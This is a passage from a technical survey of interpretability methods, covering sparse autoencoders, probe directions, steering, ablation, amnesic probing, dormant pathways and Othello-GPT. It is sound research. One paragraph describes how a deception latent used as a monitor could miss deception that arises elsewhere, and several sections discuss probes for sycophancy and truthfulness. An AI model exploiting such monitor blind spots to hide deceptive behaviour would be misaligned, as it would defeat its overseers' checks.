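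Real dictionaries probably have far fewer entries than there are atoms, and a second theorem covers this case. It shows that a dictionary with m entries, trained with suitable sparsity, approximately recovers every atom that is frequent enough compared with the total frequency of all atoms outside the m most common. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. A version of the theorem for hierarchies implies that a general feature lost to splitting should come back once the dictionary is large enough.

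Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts. About 70 per cent of the directions in the autoencoders with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger autoencoder.

For the hierarchy test, they embedded 200,000 English words and looked for latents that detected a word's first letter or first two letters. For each of four groups of words, the table gives the share on which the best "starts with a" latent fired, in two dictionaries for Google's embedding model.

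| Words beginning with | 2,048 latents | 131,072 latents |
|---|---|---|
| ah | 100% | 100% |
| ab | 24% | 95% |
| ap | 34% | 93% |
| as | 39% | 98% |

The smaller dictionary showed the pattern of the absorbing dictionary. Separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the missing words, and each latent's writing direction contained part of the general "a" direction. In the larger dictionary, the "a" latent fired on almost all the words, alongside separate latents for the letter pairs. The directions for different "a" prefixes also barely overlapped, as the median cosine between them fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072.

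Chanin and colleagues had found more absorption in wider dictionaries, and doubted that changing the size or sparsity would fix it. The two results are partly compatible. Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents per text in their largest dictionaries but only 32 in most of the small ones. When they allowed 128 in the small ones too, the dip in the middle of the size range disappeared, so most of the splitting may have come from limiting active latents too strictly.

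The two papers also differ in their assumptions. The absorbing latent for the general feature has the value f₁ − f₂, or f₁ − δf₂ if absorption is partial. A latent cannot be negative, so the reconstruction fails whenever δf₂ is larger than f₁. Peng and colleagues assume that the two values vary enough for this to happen. That is reasonable for "food" and "cheese" in a long text but doubtful for spelling, since the token "short" presumably carries about the same amount of "starts with S" each time. The prefix test also groups words by two letters, so a latent could pass with 95 per cent and still miss a particular word. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as the next place to test the theory, and the example of "short" remains unrefuted until that test is done.

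### Different runs, different latents

If a dictionary listed the network's features, training it again should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had 131,000 latents and were trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of latents appeared in more than one run. They saw such differences in several layers of three language models. An older design, which penalises the latents' values, was more stable across runs than TopK, even at the same sparsity.

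Peng and colleagues repeated the check on Google's embedding model. Two runs shared 92 per cent of their directions when the autoencoders had 512 latents, 87 per cent when they had 4,096 and 54 per cent when they had 32,768. The features that also reappeared when the autoencoder's size changed tended to be the frequent ones, as the theory of atoms predicts. The simpler explanation is that frequent patterns supply more training examples, which would make them easier to find again whether or not they are atoms.

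Even the features counted as stable may match only loosely. Peng and colleagues count two directions as matching if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. By that standard, the probe w = (1, −0.75) from the two-feature example would match the feature direction d₁, since their cosine is 0.8. Perfect stability wouldn't show that the features are the network's own either. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, but few people consider those directions the network's features.

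Dictionaries of different sizes also contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. Some latents could replace similar ones in the smaller autoencoder, while others improved its performance when added, which means that it had been missing information.

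Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the writing directions of the first, and found that the original latents could often be broken into parts. Chanin and colleagues cite an earlier example in which a latent for Einstein broke down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The last component looks like another case of absorption. Leask and colleagues conclude that dictionaries are neither complete nor made of indivisible features, and they advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

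The incompleteness is consistent with the theory of Peng and colleagues, which predicts that small dictionaries will lack rare atoms. They call the divisible latents molecules and explain them as mixtures of correlated atoms that larger dictionaries separate. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films, electrical transformers and the rotation of geometric figures. The dictionary of 131,072 had separate latents for these. But Peng and colleagues use the largest dictionary as a stand-in for the true atoms, and a still larger one might split those too.

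A network may use a feature as a unit even if the feature's direction can be split into parts. For example, later layers could use a variable for Einstein whose direction happens to overlap with those for "German" and "physicist". Splitting the Einstein vector shows how it relates to other vectors, but not which of these vectors the later layers use.

### Random networks and random directions

Researchers often judge a dictionary by whether people or language models can describe when its latents fire. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated versions of this test do not separate trained transformers from ones with random weights, which have learned nothing. This is probably because even random weights turn different words into different activations, so a dictionary can have latents that fire on recognisable words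 or groups of words. Descriptions of those latents would be accurate, but they would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned.

A related test restricts the autoencoder's training and leaves the network unchanged. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares fully trained autoencoders with versions whose reading or writing directions stay fixed at their random starting values, or whose writing directions can move only slightly. On activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the restricted versions scored close to the fully trained ones on the usual measures. TopK was the best design in the paper's tests on synthetic data but had no advantage on the real activations.

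Ordinary training may not move the directions far either. In one autoencoder, after 10 per cent of training, most writing directions still pointed almost exactly where they had at the start, though the reconstruction had already stopped improving much. Shi and colleagues take this as a warning that a dictionary can pass the evaluations with directions that have barely been learned.

These dictionaries are only partly random, because training still adjusts the half that is not fixed. An encoder can learn which of many thousands of random directions to combine for a given activation. But if a dictionary of mostly random directions scores as well on some measure as a trained one, a high score on that measure is no evidence that the trained directions are the network's own features.

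### A dictionary built from known variables

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses a task that other researchers had already traced through GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to get as close as possible to a language model with known features. The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". According to the earlier work, some attention heads detect which name occurs twice and where, and later heads use this information to avoid the repeated name and copy the other.

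This suggests three variables: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John) and which of them comes first. For each value of each variable, Makelov and colleagues computed a vector, for example

u(object = Mary) = mean activation when the object is Mary − mean activation over all sentences.

They approximated each activation as the overall mean plus the three vectors that apply to the sentence. To change the object from John to Mary, they subtracted the vector for John and added the one for Mary. They counted an edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same next word as it did when they inserted the real activation from the changed sentence. These supervised vectors did well enough on reconstruction, editing and interpretability to serve as a standard for judging autoencoders.

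An autoencoder may not have exactly one latent for "object = Mary", so for each edit, Makelov and colleagues searched for the latent to remove and the latent to add that would bring the activation closest to the target. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because a dictionary with a separate latent for every combination of two names and an order (about 100,000 latents) could make every edit perfectly by swapping the whole combination, without representing either name or the order separately.

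Autoencoders of an older design, trained on sentences from the task, reconstructed the activations well but were much worse than the supervised vectors at editing. Two newer designs, Gated and TopK autoencoders, came close to the supervised vectors. They did best when the search could use any active latents, and less well when it had to use those that best matched the variable being edited. Many latents had clear interpretations, with F1 scores above 0.8 for a name, a position or some combination. Fixing the writing directions at random values made the edits significantly worse, so the editing test can distinguish learned directions from random ones.

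This is the best evidence here that an autoencoder can find variables close to those a network uses, but the conditions were favourable. The successful autoencoders saw only sentences of this one kind, and the TopK version had three active latents per activation, one for each variable. Those trained on general web text with the older design did worse at both reconstruction and editing. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the standard also depends on a human choice of variables. They chose these three because of earlier work on the model's attention heads. A more expressive set they tried approximated much the same vectors, which is mildly reassuring.

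### Features of the data

An autoencoder is trained only on activations, which depend on the text as well as the network. In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, Heimersheim imagines a language model trained on a large text collection with Wikipedia removed. An autoencoder is then trained on the model's activations, using text that includes Wikipedia. It will probably learn latents for Wikipedia's citation syntax or its neutral style. These patterns were absent from the model's training data, so nothing in training would have led the model to reserve a direction for them. The autoencoder learns these latents because they help compress the new activations.

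Heimersheim objects to latents that exist only because a concept is common in the autoencoder's training text. He does not object if the dictionary lacks a feature that never appeared in that text. In a more worrying example, also hypothetical, an autoencoder trained on a model playing strategy games might find a latent for "strategic deception", when the model in fact uses a broader feature for power dynamics that happens to produce deception in those games. Anyone who used the latent as a monitor would miss deception that the broader feature produced elsewhere. A probe trained on the same games could fail in the same way, so training the autoencoder without labels would not avoid the probe's problem.

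The same difficulty affects any method that decomposes activations without considering the weights applied to them. Suppose two networks produce the same activations, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂, at some layer, but the later layers of the first use f₁ and f₂ separately, while those of the second use only their sum. An autoencoder trained on that layer would give the same dictionary for both, with a latent for each feature. That dictionary would be wrong for the second network, which doesn't use f₁ and f₂ as separate features.

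Training shapes a layer partly according to how later layers use it, so its activations give some evidence about what information the network uses. Two networks whose later layers compute different things are unlikely to have identical activations. But a layer can also carry information from the input that later layers don't use, and a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can't mark that information as unused.

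Autoencoders trained on different datasets learn only some of the same directions. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the directions matched across collections, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components. A good part of the dictionary therefore does not depend on the particular text, but the rest may depend on either the text or the random start. A further control is to train the same kind of autoencoder on a copy of the network with randomised weights, ideally preserving each matrix's overall spectrum so that the activations keep a similar scale. Any latent that still appears depends little on what the network learned.

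Heimersheim would accept latents as features of the model if they passed a stricter kind of test. For example, someone would be given five latents and five invented directions with similar properties, and would have to tell from the weights which were real, using at most one prompt and no dataset. This is possible in the toy models of superposition because the weights visibly line up with the features.

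### Useful without being unique

Most of these critics do not want to abandon autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues think that latents may be good tools even if they are not basic units. Heimersheim does not object to this view and asks for more evidence only from those who say that the latents are the units the model itself uses to represent the world.

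The defence has a sound basis. Both dictionaries in the "short" example reconstruct every activation exactly. Ablating latent 2 in the absorbing dictionary removes d₁ + d₂, so a researcher can correctly predict that the model will lose the first letter of "short" along with the word itself. This prediction holds even though other dictionaries are possible. Similarly, a circuit (a set of units that together produce some behaviour) can be a true account of the behaviour even if another dictionary would have given a different set.

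A latent's label can be misleading. Someone who knew latent 2 only as "the latent for *short*" would expect the model to still identify the first letter after the ablation. A circuit for "starts with S" would also need latent 6510 plus every word-specific latent that had absorbed the feature, and Chanin and colleagues warn that such circuits may be much larger than expected.

Anyone who defends latents only as tools also can't use them to rule out a probe's direction. If a dictionary is one useful description among several, the network may still use a probe direction that differs from every latent in it, as it appears to use the one for S.

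## How can one test whether the network uses the probe's direction?

Researchers test whether a network uses a direction by changing the activation along that direction and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, and ablation removes the activation's component along it. Unlike the probe's accuracy, both tests can provide evidence of use, because their results depend on the layers after the one the probe reads.

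### Steering and ablation

Let u be the probe direction scaled to length 1. Steering replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + au,

where the researcher chooses the strength a. Ablation replaces it with

h′ = h − (h·u)u.

This formula projects the activation onto the space at right angles to u, which sets the component along u to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

Suppose a later layer takes the dot product of the activation h with some vector r. Steering changes the result by a(r·u), and ablation changes it by −(h·u)(r·u). Neither has any effect if r and u are at right angles. The researcher chooses a, whereas h·u depends on how much of u the network had put into the activation. Steering therefore tests whether later layers would respond to a change along u, while ablation tests whether they respond to the amount normally present. If activations hardly ever have a component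 along u, steering can change behaviour dramatically while ablation does nothing.

Successful steering also doesn't single out one direction. If u is at 60 degrees to r, r·u is half as large as it would be if they were parallel, so a push twice as strong has the same effect. Almost any direction that isn't perpendicular to r will work if the push is strong enough.

But a strong push can produce activations that never occur on real text, and the network's behaviour there may have little to do with its normal computation. Ablation has the same problem. If the component along u usually lies between 5 and 7, setting it to zero is a large and unnatural change. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) avoids this by using

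h′ = h − ((h − μ)·u)u,

where μ is the mean activation. This sets the component to its average, about 6 in the example. The paper also repeats its steering experiments with random directions of the same length. If those change the behaviour just as much, the size of the push explains the effect.

Later layers can also repair the damage, perhaps by recomputing the concept from other information and writing it back into the residual stream. For this reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction found at layer 40 of a language model from all 80 layers. The number of responses showing the behaviour under study fell from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 out of 50 when the researchers repeated the experiment on the other half of their data. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most responses but not the behaviour. However, ablation at every layer is a less precise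 test, because the same direction may serve another purpose in a different layer.

Using random directions as a control does not rule out effects from correlated features. If the probe's direction mixes two correlated features, projecting it out damages both, and the network may use only the one that the researcher wasn't studying.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed an early form of the ablation test with a control for this problem, to find which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. For each property, they applied iterative null-space projection to the activations that feed BERT's word-prediction layer. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94 per cent of the time.

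| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
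| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues concluded that high probe accuracy does not imply that later parts of the network use the information. They also found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction, although six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

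In these experiments BERT could see the word it had to predict, so the task was mostly copying. Elazar and colleagues also tested BERT with the word hidden, as in its training, and accuracy was 57.7 per cent before anything was removed. Removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy to 56.9 per cent, compared with 57.5 for random removal. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2 per cent, compared with 57.3 for random removal. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when the word is hidden.

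For the control, they gave BERT the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. Accuracy for fine parts of speech returned to 92.7 per cent, so the loss of that property could account for most of the damage. For grammatical relations it reached only 73.8 per cent, so the projection had destroyed other information too. Even full recovery wouldn't prove that the projection had removed only the intended property, since the labels might help BERT make up for other losses.

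Barez and colleagues note that amnesic probing depends on removing a property surgically. Removing 738 directions from activations with 768 coordinates is not that precise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two more precise methods. For a property with two values, mean projection removes only the direction of the difference between the class means. This equalises the means, so one direction is enough where Elazar and colleagues removed 36 for phrase starts. LEACE also equalises the means, but with the smallest possible change to the activations. Neither method can separate the property from features correlated with it.

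### Removing one direction or every copy

Many studies remove only the probe direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested whether this removes the concept, using small networks trained to track a property of their input, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. After removing the probe direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the remaining activations. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

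Jiang explains this with a network that stores a variable y twice, as h = (y, y). A probe may read only the first coordinate. Ablating the probe's direction changes the activation to (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second coordinate. The network fails if its later layers read the first coordinate, but is unaffected if they read the second.

Removing all the readable copies of a feature can have a much larger effect than removing one. On the odd-or-even task and another about permutations, the networks lost at most 4.9 per cent of their accuracy when Jiang removed one direction. Jiang then removed directions until a new probe was at chance or 100 of the 128 were gone. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, the networks lost between 78 and 98 per cent of their above-chance accuracy, compared with less than 4 per cent when Jiang removed the same number of random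 directions. One exceptional network still solved the task after 23 removals, although a new probe was at chance. It may have stored the answer in a form that no linear probe could read.

Jiang correctly concludes that ablating a single direction cannot show whether the network needs the concept. But this test is more relevant to whether the network uses that particular direction. In the example, ablation makes the network fail only if it was reading the first coordinate. A null result is less informative, because the network could use the first coordinate and still give the same answers. This would happen if the later layers averaged the two coordinates and applied a threshold of 0.4, since ablation would only lower an average of 1 to 0.5.

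Removing two accurate directions for the same concept can also have different effects. In an unreviewed experiment published online in 2026, a difference of means and a logistic regression probe both detected sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in a Llama-3 model. Both had an AUC of at least 0.91 on new data, and steering along either direction changed how often the model was sycophantic. Removing the difference of means reduced sycophancy, but removing the logistic regression direction had no detectable effect. Someone who had tested only the removal of the logistic regression direction might have concluded that the model had no linear feature for sycophancy at the layer tested.

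### The best probe is not the best steering vector

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the directions between these two kinds of vector. They used the family

w(λ) ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹Δ,

where Δ is the difference of means, S is the covariance of the activations within each class and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction avoids variation that does not help to separate the classes, as a good probe should. When λ is large, it approaches the difference of means.

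In the earlier two-feature example, with the features independent and the second present half of the time, only the second feature varies within a class. The formula then gives

w(λ) ∝ d₁ − (0.15/(0.25 + λ))d₂.

As λ approaches 0, this becomes the reading direction d₁ − 0.6d₂ = (0.64, −0.48), which is parallel to the perfect probe (1, −0.75). At λ = 0.125 it is (0.76, −0.32), about 23 degrees from d₁. As λ becomes very large, it approaches the feature direction d₁.

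Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For a fair comparison, they scaled each push to change the models' predictions on neutral text by the same average amount. In every model and for both concepts, the best steering direction lay closer to the difference of means than the best probe did. This pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact best steering direction was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and steering tests used matched texts.

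We would expect this if probes find reading directions and steering works best along feature directions. So if steering with a probe's weights works poorly, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the feature. Sadeghi and Becker calculated their directions from the formula, so their exact results may not hold for probes trained by logistic regression.

A null result can also come from a poor direction. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied errors by medical language models. Removing three directions lowered a classifier's accuracy from 51.4 to 25.8 per cent on the data used to find them, but made no significant difference on new data. Steering along the directions didn't reliably change the model's answers, as one would expect if the directions reflected chance patterns in the original data.

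### A truth probe taken apart

A probe direction may affect behaviour because of only some of the features it reads. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for those features in a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly when given factual statements, such as ones about which country a city is in. The probe used the layer 20 activation at the prompt's last token and separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98.

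They decomposed the probe with a published sparse autoencoder that has 16,384 latents. If the autoencoder reconstructs the activation well, the probe's score is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ),

where fᵢ is the value of latent i and dᵢ is its writing direction. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents by the absolute value of w·dᵢ, which measures how strongly the probe would respond to each one. They then made a separate ranking based on the model's answer. Let M be the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". For each latent, they calculated how much a tiny change in fᵢ would change M, ignoring the sign, and averaged this over the statements.

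The rankings were related, but only weakly. Of the top 100 latents in each, 12 appeared in both, whereas chance would give less than one. The overlap was between 11 and 14 per cent for lists of 16 to 200 latents.

To test the latents' effects, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted fᵢdᵢ from the activation for every latent in a set of 16 and counted how often the model's answer flipped. The "shared" latents came from those that appeared in longer versions of both rankings.

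| Ablated | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware set | 17.6% | 40% |
| Shared latents | 12.1% | 5% |
| Latents most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Latents with the largest effect on M by gradient | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random latents | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, so the direction affects the model's behaviour. The latents most aligned with it, however, have only a modest effect.

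The activation-aware set helps explain this. To choose it, Tiwari and colleagues trained a weight between 0 and 1 for each latent so that a few latents would reproduce the probe's score, given how strongly each one fires. Only three of the resulting 16 were among the 16 most aligned. Alignment doesn't depend on how often or how strongly a latent fires. For example, a latent with w·dᵢ = 0.9 that fires at strength 1 on one statement in a hundred adds an average of 0.009 to the score, while one with w·dᵢ = 0.2 that fires at strength 5 on every statement adds 1. Ablating the first latent would hardly ever matter, although it ranks much higher by alignment.

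The comparison between shared and probe-aligned latents is less convincing, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared latents partly for their effect on M, which also defines when an answer has flipped. This can't fully explain the shared latents' advantage, because latents chosen only by their gradient flipped just 5.4 per cent of answers. The activation-aware set, chosen without looking at the answers, also did best. But the gap was smaller when the researchers ranked latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, 28 shared latents flipped 12.2 per cent of answers, compared with 8.5 per cent for 28 latents ranked highly only by the probe.

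The last column of the table casts doubt on their interpretation that the probe direction's causal effect is concentrated in the shared latents. Ablating the shared latents changed the probe's score by only 5 per cent, yet it flipped two-thirds as many answers as removing the entire direction did. Unless the model is unusually sensitive to small changes along the probe direction, most of the shared latents' effect must come from the parts of their writing directions that lie outside the probe direction.

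The flips were also lopsided, with 86 of the 800 answers changing from "True" to "False" and 4 changing the other way. This is partly because the model had answered "True" 710 times, but "True" answers also flipped at a higher rate, 12.1 per cent compared with 4.4 per cent for "False" answers. Tiwari and colleagues think that the latents carry the probe's truth signal. But the latents might instead make the model more likely to answer "True" regardless of the statement, which would produce a similar pattern.

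The main experiment covers one model, one layer and one autoencoder. An attempt to repeat the analysis with a probe for cheating in computer code failed because the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26 per cent of that probe's score. The researchers could therefore learn little about what the probe detected by ablating latents.

Tiwari and colleagues also explain why they did not decompose a logistic regression probe. Its training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 per cent at every strength of regularisation they tried, but the latents with the most weight changed. About 23 of the unregularised probe's top 30 latents remained in the top 30 under weak regularisation, 18 under a stronger setting and 4 under the strongest. A researcher therefore cannot say which features such a probe uses without also specifying the regularisation.

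### Where a count can be read and where it matters

The tests so far have compared directions within a layer, but information can also be readable in one part of a network while another part determines the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied this in a vision transformer trained to count one to ten black shapes. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes activations for each patch and for a summary token, called CLS, used to produce the final answer.

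One experiment tested this with activation patching, using one image that contained objects A and B and another that contained only A. If A's activation described only A, copying it from the first image into the second would not change the network's count. In the middle layers, however, copying it changed the count from 1 to 2, so A's activation must have contained some information about the total.

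Probes had trouble reading that total from object patches in the middle layers. In the final layers they read it with over 90 per cent accuracy, but patching the objects there no longer affected the answer. Probes could read the total from the summary token with over 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

The middle layers may contain the information even though probe accuracy was low there. The probes had to give the exact count, from 1 to 10, after training on about 750 images, while a patch can change an answer with only a rough signal. Further tests fit this explanation. In one image with three objects, copying the activation of one object raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The summary token may have had no effect in the middle layers because later layers overwrote what the researchers had copied into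 it.

Jiang found a similar mismatch in language models retrained to track how deeply brackets are nested. In Pythia-160M, a probe was 98.8 per cent accurate at layer 11, but removing a probe direction did the most damage at layer 7. A researcher who tests only the layer with the best probe may therefore miss the layer where the network depends most on the direction.

### Dormant pathways

An intervention can produce exactly the expected change in behaviour and still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units and computes

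h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The output comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit contains x but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it were not.

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves out the third unit. To patch along v, a researcher replaces only the activation's component along v with the component from another input. If the original input is 1 and the other is 5, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input were 5, although the third unit still contains 1. This happens because the patch moves information from the first unit into the second, which affects the output.

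Other tests are equally misleading. The dot product v·h is x/√2, so v is a perfect probe for x. Steering along v changes the output. Ablating v turns the activation into (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is always zero, as if the network had lost its input. But copying the first two units together from the other input gives (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1, which shows that these units do not normally carry the signal.

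Makelov and colleagues believe they found a real case in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object identification task, in which the model has to avoid the repeated name. They searched an MLP layer for a direction that controlled which of the two name positions the model treated as belonging to the repeated name. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output.

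Patching along the best direction found in the layer cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, but by only 13.5 per cent once the disconnected part of the direction was removed. Patching the whole layer increased the preference by 8 per cent. Patching along a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent, so that on average the model favoured the wrong name, and the reduction was still 127.5 per cent without the disconnected part.

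Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these effects are facts about the network's geometry, because activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore. They also object that the direction in GPT-2's MLP layer changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure on the grounds that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a component can matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself.

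The reply's main technical argument is that the test for illusions also rejects the third unit in the toy network, which everyone agrees is the right answer. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this shorter vector changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, not to 5. But Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line that the vector spans, which requires scaling it back to length 1. The output is then the full 5, so the third unit passes. The misleading direction v also passes, because the toy network has a single output and removing the disconnected part leaves every direction on the same line. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which is a reason to doubt it, though not the one Wu and colleagues give.

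Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden units would make v the working direction and the third unit part of a misleading pair. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the model. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

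Wu and colleagues are right that a dormant pathway is a real property of the network. But activating it with an intervention does not show that the network uses it on ordinary inputs, so patching the whole component remains a useful check. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) adds that this check needs some care, because patching the full residual stream had an effect of 123.6 per cent, and even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept had a larger one. The paper also points out that a patch can activate a dormant pathway without being unusually large. In the toy network, the patch along v moves the activation by 2.8, half the natural distance of 5.7 between the two inputs, so a check on size alone would miss it.

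A probe is less likely to find such a direction than a search that optimises for effects on the output, because a dormant direction doesn't help to predict the label and regularisation discourages giving it any weight. The disconnected part is a more realistic risk, since a probe can pick up information that later layers don't use.

### Small pushes

Another possible test is to measure how strongly the network responds to small changes in its activations. If a network stores features in superposition, it has to tolerate interference between them, so it might suppress small changes in most directions but respond to those along its own feature directions.

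Researchers tried this in 2026 on Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B, in preliminary work that has not been peer reviewed. They rotated an activation in an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moved. The directions included differences between the mean activations for English and Mandarin text, Python and Haskell code, and male and female subjects, each computed from two sets of 30 matched prompts. For comparison, they also rotated activations towards the writing directions of sparse autoencoder latents and towards differences between the activations of random texts.

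The networks responded to the differences of means at much smaller angles than to the random directions, while most latents behaved like random directions. The results were similar when the researchers changed the activation's length, used a later layer or measured the change in the model's predictions. They took the weak response to most latents as evidence that latents aren't the network's own features, but it could also mean that a single latent is too narrow to cause a large response. Switching from English to Mandarin may involve many features at once, and a difference of means would move all of them together, so a strong response doesn't show that a direction represents just one feature.

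An advantage of this test is that it needs neither a chosen behaviour nor a large push. However, it measures only whether the network is sensitive to a direction, not which concept the direction represents. The researchers didn't test trained classifiers, so it is not yet known whether networks respond to a probe direction as they do to a difference of means or as they do to a random direction.

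## Should the representation be attributed to the probe's direction or to the network's own features?

An intervention can show that later layers respond to a change in the activations, but more than one description may fit that change. One example is Othello-GPT, the network mentioned earlier that learned only from lists of Othello moves. Researchers built an accurate probe for the colours of the discs and used it to control the network's moves. Others then found a simpler variable that explained the same results.

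### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board, which Othello-GPT never receives as input.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. They trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

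Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares in every layer, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer and a ReLU reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. The researchers concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

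*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) replaced the colours with the labels "mine" and "yours", which depend on whose turn it is. The table gives the accuracy of each kind of probe in its best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
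| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Both groups also tested whether the network used the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "yours" vector for that square to the residual stream. If the network uses the board, it should predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Without an edit, its predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The nonlinear edits reduced this to 0.12 and the added vectors to 0.10.

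Each set of labels can be worked out from the other if we know whose turn it is. Let s be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when st = 1 and white when st = −1. If the network writes only s and t, along separate directions, reading the colour is the XOR problem again. Unlike in LLaMA-2-13B, linear probes did not find an extra direction that solved it. About half of the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 75 per cent, as the linear colour probe did.

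### What the colour probe established

The nonlinear probe showed that the activations contain enough information to compute each disc's colour, but not that the network computes it, because a probe with a hidden layer can multiply s by t itself. The linear probe's failure was evidence against a linear code for colour, but the network could still have a linear code for the board.

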